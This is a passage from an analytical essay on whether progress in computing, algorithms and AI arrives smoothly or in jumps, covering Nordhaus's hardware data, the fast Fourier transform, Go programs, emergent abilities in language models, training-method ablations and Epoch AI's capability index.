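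The bend was a change in the rate of progress, since the faster progress continued for sixty years. Whether there was also a jump in level depends on the measure. The median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as powerful as the median machine of 1900–1939. At 3% a year, that is about 150 years of progress in roughly 24 years. But the price of a unit of computing power fell only 3.6-fold between the same two periods, or about 42 years of progress, because the first electronic computers were extremely expensive as well as extremely fast. Nuclear weapons likewise showed a jump in explosive power per kilogram but not per dollar. These figures compare whole periods, so even the 94-fold gain came from a series of machines rather than one.

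Nordhaus divides the history into seven stages: calculation by hand, mechanical machines, electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. Each change gave computers a new physical basis, but none after 1945 appears as a sudden jump in progress, at least on a scale of decades. The stages overlap, with vacuum-tube machines in the data until 1961 and transistor machines from 1956. The first microprocessor dates from 1971, yet progress in the decade from 1975 was the slowest since the war. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. The jumps are probably missing because the first version of a new device was not much better value than the mature version of the old one, and overtook it only after years of small improvements.

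Fast progress also didn't require frequent new basic designs. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the three decades before 2006 came from improving a 1946 design for stored-program computers and a line of microprocessors that began in 1971. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the decline in the price of computing since 1945 came after 1971.

Other long series also have bends, but in different places. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on goals for computing research, describes three growth curves, with performance per dollar doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. It shows no break in the 1940s. In AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a tenfold gain per dollar took about four years on average over the previous quarter-century, but at the pace of the latest six to eight years, it would take 10 to 16. Coyle and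 Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also found a slowdown, but only from the mid-2010s. They took account of new types of chip and of cloud computing, where customers rent machines over the internet. Perhaps the overall price kept falling because buyers moved to these while progress in older kinds of chip stalled.

That kind of substitution smooths every long series like this. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) explains that long-run rates come from the record performances of a whole field, not from single firms or product generations. The studies it cites for steady exponential improvement include two by Koh and Magee, from 2006 and 2008, which found a different rate for each technology. Magee and Benson later estimated rates for 28 fields, which *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reprints. Processors improved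 by 36% a year, memory chips by 43%, magnetic storage by 32% and information transmission by electrical cable by 14%. Any one company's products could have stayed the same for five years and then improved suddenly without changing these figures much.

Another limitation of Nordhaus's index is that a test can include only tasks that the machines of its day could do. When computers first did something that no earlier machine could attempt, such as simulating the forces inside an atomic nucleus, the index did not move. Nordhaus thinks the index therefore understates how fast prices fell. It would also miss a step from impossible to possible, which is what people who worry about a sudden arrival of human-level AI have in mind.

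### Algorithms: long waits and large steps

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, and a better one lets the same computer do more. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers and grouped the algorithms they found into 113 families, each containing all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement if, in the worst case, its work grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier methods. For a problem with n items, going from n² operations to n counts, but going from 2n² to n² does not.

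Just under half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an algorithm whose running time grew exponentially with problem size. How algorithmic progress compares with progress in hardware depends on the size of the problem.

| Number of items in the problem | Median family's improvement per year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
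|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

After its first algorithm, each family improved an average of only 1.44 times. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth improvement of hardware with the "large, but infrequent improvements" of algorithms. An algorithm that needed n³ operations had about a 1.6% chance per year of improving to n², and one that needed n² had about a 0.5% chance of improving to n. With a million items, either step cuts the number of operations by a factor of a million. At the average post-war rate of 45% a year, hardware takes about 31 years to provide the same gain.

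Progress on the maximum subarray problem shows how uneven the steps can be. The problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that needed n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Within two years, he reduced this to n² and Shamos reduced it to about n log n. In 1982 Kadane found a method that needs only n. For a list of a million numbers, the three steps cut the number of operations by factors of a million, about 50,000 and about 20. There were no further improvements after 1982, because any method has to read the whole list.

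#### The fast Fourier transform

The best-known large step in software is the fast Fourier transform. A Fourier transform calculates the strength of each frequency in a signal, such as a recording of a chord. For a recording with N samples, the direct method calculates the strengths of N frequencies and uses N multiplications for each, or N² in total.

James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast method in 1965. It transforms the even-numbered samples and the odd-numbered samples separately, then combines the two results with N/2 further multiplications. Doing this once brings the total to 2 × (N/2)² + N/2, which saves only about half the work. But the same trick works on each half, then on each quarter, and so on down to single samples. With 1,048,576 samples (2²⁰, the nearest power of two to a million), there are 20 rounds of halving, and each round costs N/2 multiplications:

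Direct method: N² ≈ 1,100,000,000,000 multiplications

Fast method: (N/2) × log₂N = 524,288 × 20 ≈ 10,500,000 multiplications

The fast method needs about 105,000 times fewer multiplications than the direct method. A computer that does a million multiplications a second would take nearly 13 days with the direct method and about 10 seconds with the fast one. Hardware improving at its average post-war rate would take about 26 years to achieve the same speedup.

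Most users did not get all of this speedup at once. For a signal of 1,024 samples, the fast method cuts the work by a factor of only about 200. As computers grew and people began to process longer signals, the 1965 method became more useful each year without anyone improving it. So a large advance in method can reach users partly as a gradual gain, because its value depends on gradually improving hardware. The method also had precursors. Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out a version around 1805, and Danielson and Lanczos published the halving trick in 1942, but few people had much use for it before there were computers.

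#### An extreme case from cryptography

Nimbus is a cipher, a method of scrambling messages with a secret key. Its designer believed that nobody could break it with less work than trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, which would take about 10²² years at a billion keys a second. Within a year of Nimbus's publication, an attack recovered the key in about 2¹⁰ steps, or roughly a thousand. It required only 256 messages chosen by the attacker and their scrambled versions. The attack cut the work by a factor of 2¹¹⁸, equal to about 180 years of hardware progress at the post-war rate.

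This case is real but rare, and it happened mostly because Nimbus was new. Hardly anyone had tried to break the cipher before, so the 2¹²⁸ figure reflected what its designer hoped for, not the limit of what cryptanalysts could do. Ciphers that have withstood attack for many years seldom collapse like this. The attack even used an established technique, which compares how small differences between messages carry through to their scrambled versions. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a problem that looks very hard only because few people have worked on it, and AI has fewer and fewer such problems.

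#### Why working software improves more smoothly

Sherry and Thompson's method of counting makes software progress look chunkier than it is in practice. Their data leave out the gains when a programmer makes a method three times faster by managing memory better, or finds a quick way to get an approximate answer. They checked whether the improved algorithms carry hidden overhead that cancels the gains, and for the 65% of families where they could count the operations in full, the overhead made almost no difference. One exception is a 1990 method for multiplying matrices, which is so cumbersome that apparently nobody has ever used it or its successors.

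Grace found smoother progress in an earlier report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which measured the performance of whole programs in areas including game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. The data were noisy, but better software contributed roughly half as much as better hardware in some domains and about equally in others. Most of the improvements were small, and performance rose fairly smoothly from year to year. A program combines many algorithms and a lot of tuning, so a leap in one part improves the whole by less.

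Hanson asked why software and hardware should improve at similar rates. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the most plausible explanation to him is that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to explore them. Steady hardware progress would then lead to steady software progress. Chips had nearly stopped getting faster at doing one thing after another, but were still getting better at doing many things at once. He therefore predicted that algorithms that work in parallel would keep improving at the old rate, while the others would slow down.

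Sherry and Thompson's data do not fit the explanation very well. Researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s, and the share fell in later decades, even though hardware speeds kept rising rapidly through the 1980s and 1990s. But this is not a fair test, because some of those algorithms had already reached the best performance mathematically possible.

### Chess, image recognition and Go

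AI programs combine hardware, algorithms and, more recently, training data. Before language models, the most closely followed measures of their progress came from games and a yearly image recognition contest.

Elo ratings, which are based on players' and programs' results against one another, are a good measure of chess skill. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. AI Impacts tracked the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years' progress. This is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems, because the list covers only 34 years, so a single program could have supplied nearly a third of the total gain without exceeding that threshold.

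Hardware accounts for a large part of the rise. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a 2022 study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields to computing power. Steady gains in performance took exponentially more computing power. Because computing power did grow exponentially, chess ratings could rise in a roughly straight line.

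The split between hardware and software is less definite than such percentages imply. One informal comparison was between Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. Someone in 1995 with the newer program could have won while spending about a fiftieth as much on computing as the winner did. With the newer hardware instead, they could have spent far less than a thousandth as much. Hardware mattered more by that test, but software matters more if the goal is the playing strength of 2015, because the old program cannot make good use of the extra computing power however much it gets. Some algorithms improve results mainly by letting programs make better use of faster hardware.

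#### AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to place each photograph in one of a thousand categories. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto trained on graphics chips, cut it to 16.4%. The runner-up that year had 26.2%, so no other entrant beat the 2011 winner.

AI Impacts found that AlexNet was not more than ten years ahead of trend, whether measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. Calculated from the contest figures, its lead was about three years on the error rate, four on the logarithm and six on the inverse. But the earlier trend is based on just two data points. On the error rate, progress had been 2.4 percentage points a year, so even a perfect score in 2012 would have been less than ten years ahead.

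In later contests, the winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. The first two drops were about twice the 2.4-point drop of 2011, and the third was still somewhat larger. AlexNet therefore brought both a jump equal to a few years of earlier progress and a lasting increase in the rate of progress, a combination that Grace often found in other technologies. People who expect gradual progress reply that the break looks smaller after allowing for the extra hardware and effort, and that any large field has some area that is moving unusually fast. This is a fair reply about image recognition as one task among many, but it is less convincing about neural networks, since the same approach soon took over speech recognition, translation and games.

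#### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go has more possible positions than chess, and for decades programs played it badly. DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, published these ratings for its own programs and for Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs.

| Program | Elo rating | Gain over the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 (beat the European champion) | 3,144 | 1,215 |
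| AlphaGo, March 2016 (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 |

The first AlphaGo was the largest step, but how many years of progress it represents depends on the earlier trend. It would be worth twelve years if the best programs had been gaining 100 points a year, and six if they had been gaining 200. Higher spending explains part of the leap. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* reports that the cost of the computing behind Go programs reached a new peak with the match against Lee Sedol. When a program is ahead of trend partly because its owner spent far more than anyone before, some of its lead is progress that would otherwise have come in later years, when the same computing would have been cheap.

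Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view that a machine must slowly acquire the many small pieces of knowledge that a civilisation has built up. AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge of Go and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using about a twelfth as many of Google's AI chips.

AlphaGo Zero was the smallest of the four steps in playing strength, at 327 points above a program from the same company nine months earlier. But it learned suddenly, going from random moves to superhuman play in days. That would look like a jump to anyone who tested it before and after, even if the research behind it took years. Yudkowsky's evidence is therefore better on how fast one system can learn than on how far one research project can get ahead of the field.

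*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, argues, in Econlib's summary, that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human expertise, in both chess and Go. If Sutton is right, a Go program that used no human knowledge of the game continued a long trend, and its timing depended a good deal on the price of hardware.

Hanson argues that one large gain, like one large earthquake, is weak evidence. A hypothetical example shows when he is right. Suppose that leaps of AlphaGo Zero's size occur in either 1% or 5% of AI projects, and that an observer who thinks the two rates equally likely watches fifty projects. The chance of at least one leap is 40% at the lower rate and 92% at the higher, so seeing at least one multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 2.3 and raises its probability from 50% to 70%. The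 chances of at least two leaps are 9% and 72%, so seeing at least two multiplies the original odds by eight and raises the probability from 50% to 89%.

So Hanson is right that two leaps would be much stronger evidence than one, but a single leap should still shift the views of someone who started out unsure, though hardly those of someone who, like Hanson, started out confident because of the general record of innovation. Independent leaps are also hard to count. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero came from the same team and share most of their ideas, so counting them as two would overstate the evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

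Yudkowsky has described Hanson as saying that these systems are still narrow and that things will change once they become general. Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind before it was too late to matter. Hanson gave two answers, a second large leap in a row or unusually unequal citations, but neither would measure generality directly. A leap confined to board games would count towards the first, even though a method that slowly improved a thousand different tasks would not count towards either.

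### What "modestly chunky" amounts to

These records can be compared by their effective number of steps, which is low when progress is chunky. The first and last rows of the table measure progress in multiples, so every doubling counts equally.

| Measure | What counts as a step | Effective number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, 1945–2006, in multiples | Each year | 54 |
| The same, in raw computing power | Each year | about 3 |
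| Go rating, from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero | Each program | 3.3 |
| Maximum subarray problem, a million numbers, in multiples | Each new method | 2.4 |

The figure of 54 comes from Nordhaus's rates for each decade. It is close to the maximum of 61 because using a single rate for a decade spreads progress evenly over its years. If all the gain in each period had come in a single leap, the figure would be about 5. His rates alone aren't enough to place the true figure between 5 and 54, but he describes the progress as "virtually continuous", which suggests that the true figure is much closer to 54.

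The second row uses the same data. When computing power per dollar grows by a logarithmic 61% a year, the latest year accounts for 46% of all the raw power a dollar can buy, and the previous year accounts for another 25%. A perfectly steady exponential curve is therefore very chunky by this measure. Both scales are valid. Multiples are suited to judging whether engineers were surprised, because engineers expected a doubling, while raw power is suited to people who need a fixed amount of computing for some task, because most of it will arrive in the last few years before they have enough.

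Counting each program or method as one step also leaves out the smaller improvements within it. DeepMind's researchers made many changes between published versions of AlphaGo, and counting those changes separately would give a higher effective number of steps. For hardware, "modestly chunky" might reasonably mean several dozen effective steps over sixty years, not far from the hundred or so implied by Hanson's estimate for AI. For a single problem or game, it often means two or three effective steps.

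Part of this difference is real, and part comes from averaging over many tasks. If 100 tasks each went from a score of 0 to a score of 100 in its own randomly chosen year of a twenty-year period, every task would have an effective number of one, the chunkiest possible. But about five tasks would jump each year, give or take two, so the average score would rise by about five points a year for twenty years. Progress would look smooth to someone who saw only the average, while someone working on a single task could see none for years and then all of it within one year.

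Averages hide leaps only when the leaps come at different times. If one discovery had lifted sixty of the hundred tasks in the same year, the average would have jumped by sixty points. A smooth average is therefore good evidence that no discovery did this, which bears directly on Yudkowsky's claim that a few insights into thinking in general could be decisive. The electronic computer sped up every kind of calculation, and it left a visible bend in Nordhaus's series. Among the advances in AI before language models, neural networks came closest to lifting many tasks together, but they took several years.

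The economist Joshua Gans has modelled a similar pattern in current AI. As Econlib describes his 2026 paper, larger scale raises the average quality of a system's answers fairly steadily, but performance on similar tasks stays uneven, so a system can excel at one request and fail at another that differs by a few words. Published test scores show users the average, but users need to know whether the system can do their own task.

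The hundred imaginary tasks also show why jobs can change more abruptly than test scores. Suppose a job requires ten particular tasks, and a machine is no use to the employer until it can do all ten. After 18 of the twenty years, the average score is about 90, but the chance that the machine can do the whole job is only 35%. Over the last two years, that chance rises to 100%, while the average score rises by ten points, no faster than before.

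## Experiments on whether skills and methods arrive in jumps

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Unlike the history of Go programs, the training of a language model can be repeated many times, at different sizes or with one part swapped, to see which abilities appear. These experiments can test whether individual skills appear suddenly as models grow, and whether the methods for building models improved in a few large steps or many small ones.

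### Smooth prediction, sudden skills

Researchers score a model's predictions by its loss. For each token, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, and 50% gives 0.69. The average loss L falls along a very regular curve as the amount of computing C used in training grows:

L = E + k × C^(−α)

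E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. With α at 0.09, a typical value for small models, using ten times as much computing removes about 19% of the loss above E. Researchers call such curves scaling laws, and some have held while computing grew by a factor of more than ten million.

A model's loss gives little idea of what it can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of skills that seemed absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and calls them emergent abilities. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Another test is to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing,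 and its developers suspected that its design was wrong for the task. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computing, later beat guessing without the redesign they had suggested.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring. Most of these tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer. If each of n tokens is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ. The same formula applies to a task of 20 steps:

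| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 67% |

The jump in the last column is an artefact of scoring whole tasks. Nothing sudden happened inside the model, and anyone who had measured single steps could have seen the improvement coming. But a user who needs the whole task done still sees a jump, because the system goes from failing nearly always to succeeding two times in three. Someone who needs a correct set of accounts can't use one with four mistakes in unknown places, just as the product with sixteen parts does nothing until the last part is in place.

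All-or-nothing scoring does have a limit to how sudden it can make things look. If the loss on each step is ℓ, the chance of finishing n steps is e^(−nℓ). Going from 1% to 50% requires ℓ to fall by a factor of 6.6, however long the task is. If a model a hundred times larger has a tenth of the loss per step, that takes a model about 44 times larger. Longer tasks become possible later, but on a logarithmic scale of model size their curve is no steeper. (Real errors are not independent. They cluster on hard steps, which raises the chance of a perfect run at a given average accuracy.)

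Schaeffer and his co-authors tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models improved abruptly when the researchers scored each answer as all-or-nothing, but smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, they found that even the small models occasionally succeeded. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions.

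Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could disguise steady gains as a jump. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps were in classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer's group used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) objected that this score can improve without any gain in skill. Lower scores are better, and with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first scores 1.5 on average, while one that always spreads it evenly scores 0.75, though neither needs to read the question. Du's group still found tipping points under continuous scores, once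 models reached a certain loss.

### Jumps that survive smooth scoring

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. They taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. The split remained when the models were graded with a continuous score based on the loss of the worst-predicted token.

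The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size could still see a sudden jump at the size where a run first happened to succeed. But luck does not explain every jump, because highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when the researchers varied the number of layers. This suggests a minimum model size for the skill.

The same team then tested a real language model with half a billion parameters. They randomised its top layers 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some versions scored near zero and others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large reached that level consistently. The skill separating the low-scoring versions from the others was simply answering in the multiple-choice format, so the result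 is less dramatic than it sounds.

Jumps also happen within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined saved snapshots of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so right-or-wrong marking can't have caused this jump. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while every model with at least 160 million parameters did.

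Baherwani's team traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. To continue a repeated sequence, the network needs some heads that look at the previous token and others that copy. When the researchers put the finished attention patterns into the snapshot from just before the jump, the snapshot recovered most of the skill. This resembles the missing gear that Hanson's critics describe, because the rest of the network was largely ready.

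If skills arrive in jumps, we need to explain why the average loss falls smoothly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on a typical token stayed level, fell quickly, then levelled off again. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and adding up these drops reproduced the smooth average curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, also found frequent breakthroughs that don't show up in the average loss.

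So the last section's example of a hundred imaginary tasks, each jumping in its own year, is a fair picture of how these networks learn. A jump in one skill barely changes the average loss. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by 0.0005, which is too small to notice on a chart, even if the skill matters a great deal.

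The two 2026 experiments gave different results on timing. Wang's group found that the loss on a given token fell at nearly the same point in runs with different seeds, while Baherwani's group found that the timing of a skill was largely random. Model size may explain part of the difference. Baherwani's models were much smaller, and some could barely learn the tasks, so chance could have a larger effect on timing.

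In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, so the scoring rule affects what the model learns as well as how its progress looks. If only a complete solution earns a reward, a model that never finishes gets almost no information about how to improve. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that training on progressively longer tasks under this kind of reward produces long plateaus followed by rapid rises. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same pattern in practice, in models of 4 billion and 14 billion parameters from different developers, on tasks that included writing code to simulate bouncing balls.

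It is hard to say how common jumps are across all skills. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that only 39% of cases closely followed a simple line relating performance to loss. The other 61% were not all jumps, since scores can also level off, fluctuate or get worse. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. That seems right, though the clearest evidence for jumps that scoring doesn't explain comes from small models and narrow skills such as copying a sequence. A jump during training also affects outsiders less than a jump between products. Developers may see a skill appear within a day, but users see only the finished model, which already has thousands of such skills.

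### One large step in training methods

Models also improve because people find better ways to train them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a trend to hundreds of published models. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months per halving, it would fall by a factor of about 20,000 in a decade. The trend alone can't show whether the gains came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

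Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure the effect. They varied five components of a small model, including the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and the way the model keeps track of word order. For each change, they measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes increased the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together increased it by less than a factor of ten.

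The researchers then compared whole designs. Before 2017, many language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The leading type was the LSTM. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of most language models, uses attention to let each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach's team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes.

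The exponent α in the scaling law, which measures how fast the loss falls with more computing, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. Removing four of the transformer's post-2017 improvements lowered its exponent only to 0.089, so most of the difference came from the change from LSTM to transformer.

Because the two designs have different exponents, the transformer's advantage grows with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2017 gives about 77 times. At the budgets of 2023, Gundlach's team divided the total gain like this:

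| Change | Reduction in computing needed | Share of the gain, in multiples |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction to an influential recipe from 2020. The recipe put most additional computing into larger models, but the 2022 work showed that developers should increase model size and training text equally.

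These shares give an effective number of steps of about 1.8, however finely one divides the last row. That is far fewer than the roughly one hundred comparable steps implied by Hanson's view of AI, and close to the figures for single algorithms in the last section. But the experiment treats the whole change from a plain LSTM to an early transformer as one step. It leaves out later LSTM variants and does not count the separate ideas that went into the transformer, so the research took more and smaller steps than the table shows.

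How many years ahead of its time the transformer was depends on the trend it is measured against. At Ho's rate, a 77-fold gain equals about four and a half years of progress, well short of the ten that AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump. But Ho's trend includes the transformer itself. The other changes in the table together gave less than a tenfold gain over eleven years, and at that pace a 77-fold gain would take about 21 years.

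Like the fast Fourier transform, the transformer became more valuable after its introduction in 2017 as people used it on larger problems. Computing budgets for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so part of what looked like steady invention may have come from using more computing on one invention. The measured rate of progress also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of modern transformers improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler transformer.

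The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it comes from extending curves measured on tiny models to compute budgets roughly 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach's team raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the loss measured at one small budget fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain. The team also acknowledges that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as thoroughly as transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

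### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Ho's personal best guess in 2026, including later training stages | Recent years | about 10 times (range 2 to 50) |

Much of the difference comes from training data. Gundlach's experiments all used the same collection of web text, so they could not measure any gain from better text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability across different designs, but only while the training data stays the same. Ho's trend covers models whose developers had also improved their data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that better data accounts for most of the gain. He compares Llama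 2, trained on mostly random web pages, with the newer Qwen3, whose developers added vast amounts of synthetic maths and code.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They judged the results by ten fairly easy sets of questions, since losses on different texts are not comparable. At their largest budget, better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. This is consistent with Gundlach's finding about the transformer, because their oldest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer. After the transformer, most of the measurable progress came from collecting and filtering text, but it was not steady. One well-known collection gave much worse results on these questions than its predecessor, perhaps because its creators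 favoured variety over filtering.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 trend study, reviews the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and finds error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Labs do not publish how much computing many models used, and tests seldom stay difficult long enough to give a long trend. Ho's guess in the table is personal, not Epoch AI's. It is higher than the other figures partly because it includes the training that follows basic text prediction, such as reinforcement learning. Ho also calls Gundlach's extrapolation heroic and points out that abilities improved over the past year without much growth in training budgets, which is hard to explain if nearly all progress comes from using old inventions at larger scale.

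Ablation studies are also unreliable when innovations depend on one another. Suppose two changes make training four times as efficient together and do nothing separately. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so a researcher who multiplies the two results gets a gain of sixteen times. In Gundlach's experiments, multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7 times, but the combined gain was 7.9 times. Similarly, Patel and Han's yearly rates show a combined gain of about 15 times over six years from the new data and designs, compared with 44 times when the separate gains are multiplied.

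An important innovation can also look worthless when tested on small models. Patel and Han think many design changes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, and a model that trains on a few chips in a day seldom has that problem. Gundlach's team adds that some methods might make small models worse but large ones better. Developers who can't afford large tests would discard such a method, so a developer who can might be the only one using it for a while.

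## What measurements of frontier AI show

Judging whether finished models have improved in jumps requires a scale that covers several years. But benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. By then the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them.

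### One scale from many tests

Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Where the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one is than the other. For each benchmark there is an S-shaped curve that links a model's capability C to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

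D is the difficulty of the benchmark, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%, and a is how steeply scores rise around that point. If D is 150 and a is 0.2, models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Each ten-point rise in capability adds about 38 percentage points to the score in the middle of this range, but only about 10 at either end. The score on a single benchmark can therefore jump even when capability is rising steadily.

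Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The index can show whether progress has sped up, but not how far away human-level AI is. It also has the same faults as the benchmarks it is built from. Developers can tune a model for popular tests, and a specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field. Each new result also slightly changes older models' scores, because Epoch AI calculates all the scores together.

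### The step of September 2024

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a table from September 2026, Epoch AI scores o1-preview at 135.8 and o1-mini at 136.6. The previous record was 130.0, set 84 days earlier by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 6.6-point rise was the largest between consecutive records since GPT-4 in March 2023.

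In years of earlier progress, calculated as AI Impacts does, the size of the step depends on which earlier rate one chooses:

| Earlier trend | Points per year | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Line through all the records of non-reasoning models, 2023–2025 | 6 | 0.9 years |
| Estimate with data back to December 2021 | 8 | 0.6 years |

The largest figure depends heavily on GPT-4's score, whose 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the score were at the bottom of that interval, the earlier rate would be about 7 points a year and the step would equal only eight months of progress at that rate.

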